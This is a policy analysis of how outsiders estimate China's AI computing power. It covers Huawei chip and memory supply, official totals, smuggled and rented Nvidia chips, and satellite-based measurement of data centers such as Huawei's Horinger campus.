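Chipmakers keep their yields secret. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had yields below 50% on this class of chip, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield falls exponentially with die area because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. This is probably why Huawei cut the die to about 400 square millimeters for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. If the defect rate stayed the same, the yield would rise from 50% to 66%, and one wafer would make about 47 chips instead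 of 20. An observer who knew the right number of wafers but missed the redesign would report less than half the real number of chips. The error in H100e would be smaller, since a 950 is only about half as fast as an H100 in 8-bit operations, while a 910C is about 80% as fast.

The supply also includes wafers made outside China. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so those could go into a million 910Cs without any wafers from SMIC.

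#### High-bandwidth memory

A finished die is of little use without memory, and in 2026 Huawei is shorter of memory than of anything else. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the HBM it can get. Part of the supply is a stockpile of foreign HBM that Chinese companies bought before US controls took effect around the end of 2024. The calculation runs as follows:

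- Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, or 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, which is 166 million.
- By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, this used up 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for about 280,000 more working 910Cs.

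The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed 80%. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, there was enough left for only 150,000 chips. No outsider has seen the stockpile, and small errors in estimating its size and how much has been taken from it can add up to a large error in what is left.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI adds up all of Huawei's sources of memory to estimate its production in 2026.

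| Chip | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's share is just under 4%. It reaches only 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals. *The Wall Street Journal* separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which supports the number of chips but not the mix of chips.

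For 2028, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100e using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The main assumptions are:

- CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it.
- XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and Huawei gets all of it.
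- Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028.

The drop in Huawei's share from 4% in 2026 to 1% in 2028 is not a forecast of decline, because only the 2026 figure includes smuggled and stockpiled memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share would double, from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. The 2028 figure also leaves out chips with slower Chinese memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Another 750,000 of those chips would raise its 2028 output to roughly 1.4 million H100e. Huawei's published plans do not include more of them, but a memory shortage could change those plans.

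The reasons for the gap also change. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these make Nvidia's total computing power output nearly 200 times what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total of about 100 times. The 9-times estimate depends on an Nvidia chip whose specifications are not final. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2028 share at 3.2% when it compares memory bandwidth instead of operations per second.

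The absolute amount is also hard to judge from a share of Nvidia's output. A million H100e a year is nearly as much as all the compute Epoch AI could assign to Chinese owners at the end of 2025.

### The case for faster Chinese growth

Blablová and Rahman report that Huang said of China in 2025, "We're very, very close." He was not neutral, since he was lobbying President Trump at the time to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. But there are better reasons to think the estimates may be too low.

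Huawei has beaten low expectations before. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend chips for the year, and Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000. That record is less impressive than it looks because Huawei relied heavily on dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and it is running out of both.

Chinese memory production could also grow very quickly after 2028. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is at least twelve times its 2028 output but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

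Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to sell systems that link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The performance of these systems is hard to judge because Huawei has not published the relevant network measurements. Huawei's software is also well behind Nvidia's, though it should improve as more Chinese developers are forced to use it.

Huawei hopes to get around its lack of advanced manufacturing equipment by stacking layers of circuits. The first Ascend chip to use this technique is due in 2030. The accounts of foreign equipment suppliers may give outsiders some warning of whether the plan is working. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for bonding dies together, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The figure does not show which Chinese companies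 bought the machines or what they make with them.

These arguments are stronger for 2030 than for 2028, because the stacked chips and the largest increase in memory both come late. If Epoch AI is badly wrong about the years before then, the most likely reason is that Huawei gets much more foreign memory than anyone has noticed.

### Official Chinese totals

The Chinese government publishes totals of its own. It put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, measured at 16-bit precision. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. To compare this with a total in H100e, one has to divide by the H100's rate in the same format, which is 0.989 × 10^15:

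**(788 × 10^18) ÷ (0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 797,000 H100e**

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rate would give 398,000, half the correct figure.

The converted total is close to the 845,000 H100e that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the same date. That figure combines about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia, 180,000 from Huawei's 2024 production, and half of Huawei's 2025 production. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the official total may cover a different set of chips.

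Mixing number formats can make comparisons badly misleading. Chip makers now advertise speeds at 4-bit precision, at which Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, about 58,000 B300s (810 racks) also add up to 788 EFLOPS, so one large American data center could appear to match the whole of China. Measured in H100e, those B300s come to about 146,000, less than a fifth of the Chinese total.

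Comparing figures from careful sources can also mislead if the sources use different number formats. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was three times as fast as Huawei's, using 16-bit speeds. A year later, Epoch AI found that it was nearly seven times as fast, using 4-bit speeds. At 8 bits, the gap grew from about three times to about five. Part of the apparent widening was therefore real, because Huawei's Ascend 950 is slower than its 910C, and part came from the change of format.

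A compute total is hard to convert into a chip count if its precision isn't stated. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If this is a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100e, which would mean China added more in six months than Huawei made in the whole year, at a time when legal sales of Nvidia chips had largely stopped. If it is an 8-bit figure, it equals 803,000 H100e, which would mean China added almost nothing. Both are hard to believe, and smuggled chips or a change in what the government counts could also be part of the explanation.

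Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more cautious when they compared countries' AI computing clusters. They included only verified Chinese systems, told readers to treat the result as a lower bound, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

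## Estimating smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Sales records identify only the first buyer of a chip. If a front company in Malaysia buys a chip and ships it to China, a count based on those records assigns it to Malaysia. If a Chinese company rents a chip that stays in Malaysia, the count has the right country but misses the user. Smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, and chips rented abroad may have given Chinese companies additional computing power equal to more than half of the total inside China.

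*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes a smuggling operation that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data center to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Other smugglers have labeled their shipments as tea or toys.

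A smuggling operation can leave evidence when the chips leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and again when someone sells them in China (resale). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total smuggling separately from each kind of evidence. Since nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, the two estimates should be about the same.

Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives every uncertain number a range. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval spans the central 90% of results. The simulation shows how the analyst's uncertainties combine, but it doesn't correct for ranges the analyst got wrong.

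### Estimating from known cases

Epoch AI collected 12 cases of alleged diversion from 2024 and 2025. Two of them account for almost 90% of the computing power.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment and one guilty plea; the company's co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports of chips that nobody has accounted for |
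| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 28,000 | Court cases and journalists' interviews with smugglers |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors allege that people connected with it sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. On March 19, 2026, US authorities arrested the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two colleagues, whom they accuse of faking documents and using dummy equipment to get through audits (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, over forged export documents (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)). In October, a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded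 guilty to four counts (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)).

Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme, but the number of chips is less certain. The indictment explicitly links only $510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. Its estimate of 141,000 H100e is for the full $2.5 billion and assumes that half of the 80,000 chips were B200s, which count as 2.5 H100e each.

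The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse, or at a site that Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

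Known cases can be turned into a total as follows:

**chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

The table shows the result for three detection rates. The middle column assumes that all of the roughly 300,000 H100e in known cases reached China, and the right-hand column assumes that 150,000 did. The lower figure comes from taking the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, adding the smaller cases, and subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting, as Epoch AI's model does.

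| Detection rate | All 300,000 H100e arrived | 150,000 H100e arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 1,200,000 | 600,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column is close to the result of the full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which changes the total by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of two for uncertainty about the known cases.

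Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median of about 25% partly on detection rates for other hidden offenses (25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in the company's records. The study's main text gives the range as 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. With an upper limit of 60%, the lowest total in the right-hand column would be 250,000 instead of 190,000.

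A single detection rate for all cases may also be wrong. At 25%, investigators would have missed three billion-dollar schemes as large as Supermicro's for every one they found, which is a lot. If large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, most of the big ones may already be public, and the true total would be toward the low end. But an investigation can stay secret for a long time. The US government put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company well before the public heard of the case.

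### Estimating from sellers in China

China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States has banned for export, so many dealers advertise openly. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 dealers and spoke to 25 of them. Around the end of that year, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 132 listings for banned chips. If the sellers were honest about their stock, they had about 100,000 H100s in total. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest sellers may not advertise.

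The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells:

**chips per year = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips sold through them**

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers each sold 204 to 12,000 smuggled chips, with both ranges taken from Grunewald and Fist. Values near the middle of these ranges, 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, because some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling. Dividing by 82% raises the total to about 146,000.

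The range around that figure runs from fewer than 8,000 chips, the product of the two low values, to 1.8 million, the product of the two high values. The total is extremely uncertain if all sellers' volumes rise and fall together. If each seller's volume varies independently, the differences mostly cancel out and the total looks more precise than it should. Epoch AI assumes something in between.

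Less reporting covered the number of sellers in 2025, so the range for that year is wider, from 20 to 200. Epoch AI also allows for larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had banned the H20. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of banned chips reached China in those months, including about $400 million through one company, Gate of the Era.

Over both years the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could be too high if one dealer runs several online shops, or if dealers sell to one another and the same chip is counted twice.

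### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the estimates by repeatedly drawing a random result from each simulation and taking a weighted average of the two. Diversion gets more weight because its cases include specific quantities. The median of these averages is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale estimate, even though the diversion estimate has more weight. This is because both simulations occasionally produce very high results, which pull up the averages. Averaging also narrows the interval, since a very high result from one simulation is usually averaged with an ordinary result from the other.

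The narrower interval is justified only if the two estimates have independent errors. Their errors may not be independent, because five small cases appear in both estimates and the chips that the *Financial Times* traced may include some of Supermicro's. If Epoch AI had instead drawn each result from one simulation or the other, the interval would have been roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

The lower end is also uncertain. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that China received more than 300,000 smuggled H100e, but its diversion estimate goes as low as 180,000. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in Malaysia, a total below 300,000 would be quite possible.

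### How independent the published estimates are

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. For 2025, ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 chips and Epoch AI 280,000.

The gap for 2025 is larger in computing power, with ChinaTalk estimating 312,000 H100e and Epoch AI estimating 480,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were from the powerful Blackwell generation, which the *Financial Times* found to be the most widely available, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. ChinaTalk's total for both years is 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

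These numbers agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese sellers from the same study. All three also depend on a few newspaper investigations. The diversion half of Epoch AI's study is the main new approach, and it depends on a guess about the detection rate.

A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The earlier estimate had missed a large amount of smuggling that had already happened.

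The kind of smuggling that came to light also changed. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that large cloud companies acting as fronts were operating alongside small shell companies in 2024. Since then, the main evidence has involved large corporate buyers. An estimate based on the number of online dealers may be a poor measure of a trade in which a few companies place orders worth billions of dollars.

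### Checking trade records

When one country exports goods to another, the exporting country records what leaves and the importing country records what arrives. Analysts call these records mirror statistics, and a large difference between them can be a sign of smuggling.

In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling could explain this gap well, because the sender has to hide the shipment from Malaysian customs, while the buyer in China is not breaking Chinese export law and has less reason to lie. If the full $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers with the same mix of chips as Supermicro's, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e.

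Part of the difference has innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to China, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, and the "servers" category includes machines without AI chips.

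The 180,000 H100e also cannot be added to the 660,000, because many of the same chips could be in both figures. The trade figures are more useful as a check, since they do not depend on journalists or an assumed detection rate. They make it more likely that many chips went through Malaysia, but they do not show how many went by other routes.

Individual shipments can be traced too. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the alleged value of the Supermicro scheme. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as a small part of a much larger contract. Records like these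 can identify buyers and routes, but they would be a poor basis for estimating a national total.

C4ADS also investigated Megaspeed's ownership and found a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China. This gives investigators a reason to look harder for the missing chips, but it is not evidence of where they are.

Customs officers catch some smuggled shipments. In June 2026, Malaysia seized 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, which the sender had declared as computer components (OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026)). If each server held the usual eight chips, the seizure included 576 chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved almost 500 times as many in 2025.

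Other governments can use the same methods, often without their own intelligence services, because many countries publish trade statistics. After Russia invaded Ukraine, US Senate investigators found that imports from American chip companies had risen enormously in Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan, which suggested that traders were sending the chips on to Russia. Grunewald and Fist also cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, in six months. Ukrainian soldiers could also take apart captured Russian weapons to see which chips were inside, an option that observers of China lack.

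### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia's best chips from cloud providers in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives several examples:

- In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.
- Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.
- At least eleven Chinese organizations with links to the state have sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

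Tencent's 15,000 chips amount to 37,500 H100e, more than the Chinese designer Cambricon sold in 2025. Such rentals were generally legal when Tencent signed its contract. The US rule of November 2026 restricts them, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to find the highest and lowest plausible totals. The upper limit starts with all the chips that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025:

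1. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e.
2. Without chips sold to China or to companies that do not run cloud services, about 16 million remain.
3. Without the chips that American frontier developers use, about 11 million remain.
4. After a further adjustment for smaller owners, about 9 million are available to rent.

The figure of 9 million H100e is an upper limit, not a realistic estimate, because Chinese companies could use that much only if they rented every available chip and left none for anyone else. The lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the real figure is probably close to the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. Even 670,000 H100e would add about 60% to the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies held, not counting smuggled chips.

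ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad total 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up the known projects, then multiplies the total to allow for unreported ones. The multiplier is a guess, like the detection rate for smuggling. The largest known project is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

Unlike smugglers, who try to leave no record, cloud providers have to know whom to bill. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. A government could require them to answer. Chinese customers might still hide behind subsidiaries or resellers, but the government would have a better starting point than press reports.

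Chinese companies can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and a foreign data center. But during training, chips mainly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and a delay in communicating with the engineers in Beijing does little harm. Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in Southeast Asia. Chinese rules against sending user data abroad may be the bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out.

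Renting chips provides less secure access than owning them, because a foreign government can order the provider to cut off the customer. Rented chips also complicate comparisons between countries. If Oracle owns a chip in Johor and rents it to a Chinese company, the chip counts toward Malaysia's total by location, the United States' by owner, and China's by user. Anyone who uses different counting methods for different countries may count the chip twice or leave it out.

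### Adding up China's compute

ChinaTalk adds rented and smuggled chips to those that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home.

| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
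| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e of this is inside China, so even a complete count of the chips there would leave out more than a third of what Chinese companies can use.

Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's raises the total to about 3.05 million. Replacing ChinaTalk's rental estimate with King's lower limit reduces the total to about 2.5 million. The total includes retired chips, so it is probably somewhat high.

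ChinaTalk adds up the low values and the high values in the table separately and presents the result, 1.8 to 4.8 million, as a 90% interval. The true total would reach 4.8 million only if all four estimates were far too low. If their errors are independent, an interval of roughly 2.2 to 4 million would be more appropriate. This narrower interval would still depend on the guesses about undetected smuggling and unreported rental.

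#### The check from demand

A second ChinaTalk analyst approached the question from the other direction, by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services and developers need. The two analysts compared results only after finishing. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously.
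2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so those uses require 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, this requires another 128,000 H100e.
4. The minimum is therefore about 558,000 H100e.
5. If China uses only 20% of all its chips at any time, the total is 2.8 million.

The final figure matches the supply count almost exactly. But the match depends on the 20% used in the last step, which the analyst chose based on conversations and other people's estimates. The table gives the results for other values.

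| Share of all chips in use | Implied total H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |
| 40% | 1.4 million |

At 40%, the implied total is half the supply count and less than ChinaTalk counts inside China alone. The workload would have to be twice as large for the two totals to agree again. That is possible, since the analyst had little information on surveillance or military use and may have missed other uses.

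The 20% figure is probably too low. Steps 2 and 3 already allow for idle time, including the eight months a year when training clusters stand unused. ChinaTalk also cites idle training hardware as one reason for the 20%, so it seems to count some idle time twice. Chips in transit or in unfinished buildings cannot explain the rest, since they made up only about a fifth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

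Chinese developers also complain of having too few chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages of compute are holding back Chinese AI. Companies short of compute would not normally leave four fifths of their chips idle. The idle chips could belong to other organizations, or be too old or too hard to program for the developers who need more. If so, much of the 2.8 million would be of little use for frontier AI.

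The utilization rate matters even more when demand is growing. ChinaTalk calculates that if Chinese use of AI models grew fivefold during 2026 and utilization stayed at 20%, China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. At full utilization, the same workload would require only 2.3 million, so Chinese companies could handle it with the 2.8 million they already had by raising utilization to about 80%. Rapid growth in Chinese AI services therefore does not by itself show that China has acquired more chips.

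## Measuring known data centers from satellite images

An analyst can use satellite images of a data center to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment can remove, and from that estimate its electricity use and the number of chips inside. Sales records and smuggling cases can give a national total, but they seldom show which building the chips are in.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization does this for its public database of AI data centers. The procedure has six steps:

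1. Find the site's approximate location.
2. Pick out the data center from the buildings around it.
3. Work out when construction finished and the chips started running.
4. Identify and count the cooling equipment.
5. Convert the cooling capacity into IT power, the electrical power that the computing equipment draws.
6. Infer which chips are inside and calculate how many of them that power could run.

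### Finding and recognizing a site

The search for a data center usually starts with written sources. For example, *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and other sources placed them in Madison County. Epoch AI's analysts searched free satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

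A modern AI data center has three features that together distinguish it from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rows of rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, form a row of plain rectangular boxes along the building. They have no fans on top.
- A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot full of metal frames and cables.

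The third feature, the substation, looks different in some other countries. Chinese operators often put it inside a rectangular building, with only the cables showing, and some operators in the Gulf do the same because of the heat. An analyst who has learned from American examples could miss these substations.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Recognizing equipment requires pixels of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Governments without their own satellites can afford to buy images of a list of known sites, but clouds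 may delay a usable picture.

### Dating a building

A series of images shows when workers cleared the land, put up the walls, finished the roof and installed the cooling. It is harder to tell when the chips began to run. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for a Google site in Nebraska, dates the start of operations in the first building to April 2024, because by then the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five.

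Dates of this kind can be wrong by months. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in April 2026 it moved the date by which it expected OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to have 600 megawatts in operation from April 1 to late May, because a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied that only 200 megawatts were operating. In the same month, Epoch AI removed several buildings from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus after an industry expert familiar with the project explained that they were not the ones Meta had refitted for AI. Both corrections relied on information from people who knew the sites, and an American analyst studying a Chinese data center will hear from such people less often.

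### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits the computing it can do. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. From the capacity of one unit, the calculation is:

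**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead is there because power supplies and lights also give off heat, so the cooling has to handle somewhat more than the IT power. A second formula gives the power that the whole site can draw:

**total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

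In an image of one of Google's Omaha buildings, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute carry off 4,396 watts, so the permitted capacity is:

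**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts**

The estimate from the image was therefore within 1% of the permit. This confirms the cooling capacity, but not the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, an analyst who applied the formula to this image alone would get an IT power of 175 to 210 megawatts. That is more than twice the 79 megawatts Epoch AI lists for each Omaha building. Spare cooling towers might account for some of the difference.

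#### How large the errors are

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate of IT power from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI estimates that each IT power figure has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a range of 71 to 140 megawatts for an estimate of 100 megawatts.

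The model may do worse on new sites than these checks suggest, because Epoch AI reduced its largest error by adjusting the model using the same reference data it was checked against. Product specifications show that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice, but it has been able to check only a few sites.

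Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat than similar-looking towers. The estimate was implausible enough to reveal the mistake, but an error of a factor of two might have gone unnoticed.

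Other evidence can narrow the range. In the United States, the air-quality permit for a data center's backup generators lists their number and size. Operators used to install enough generators to cover the site's full power, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly install fewer, so counting generators can underestimate the site's power. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. In a country that does not publish permits, a count of the cooling equipment may be the only source.

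### From power to chips

If the analyst knows the type of chip, the number follows from the power:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia system. A chip rated at 700 watts then needs about 1,220 watts of IT power, so 100 megawatts could run 82,000 of them.

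The type of chip is almost never visible. In most cases Epoch AI infers it from the chips that the owner had recently bought, allowing about three months between sale and use. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mixture of the two newest TPUs. An error in the opening date can therefore lead Epoch AI to assign the wrong generation of chips to a building.

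This also means the result is not an independent check on the sales count. If Epoch AI is wrong about which chips a company bought, its estimates for that company's data centers will be wrong too. The power estimate is a better check because the analyst can get it without sales data.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Epoch AI has applied the method to one of China's largest known AI data centers, a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It published a full report on November 6, 2026, and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a shorter version. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, so it is hard to tell from the buildings' size what they are used for. In the North zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the roof next to it has no recognizable cooling. AI servers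 would need far more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out.

That left four finished buildings with dense rows of cooling equipment in the other two zones. The cooling model gives them a combined IT power of 286 megawatts. But a building with enough cooling for a full set of servers may be partly empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's database entry, multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings to about 216 megawatts. Nobody outside Huawei seems to know whether its buildings are fuller than others in the development zone.

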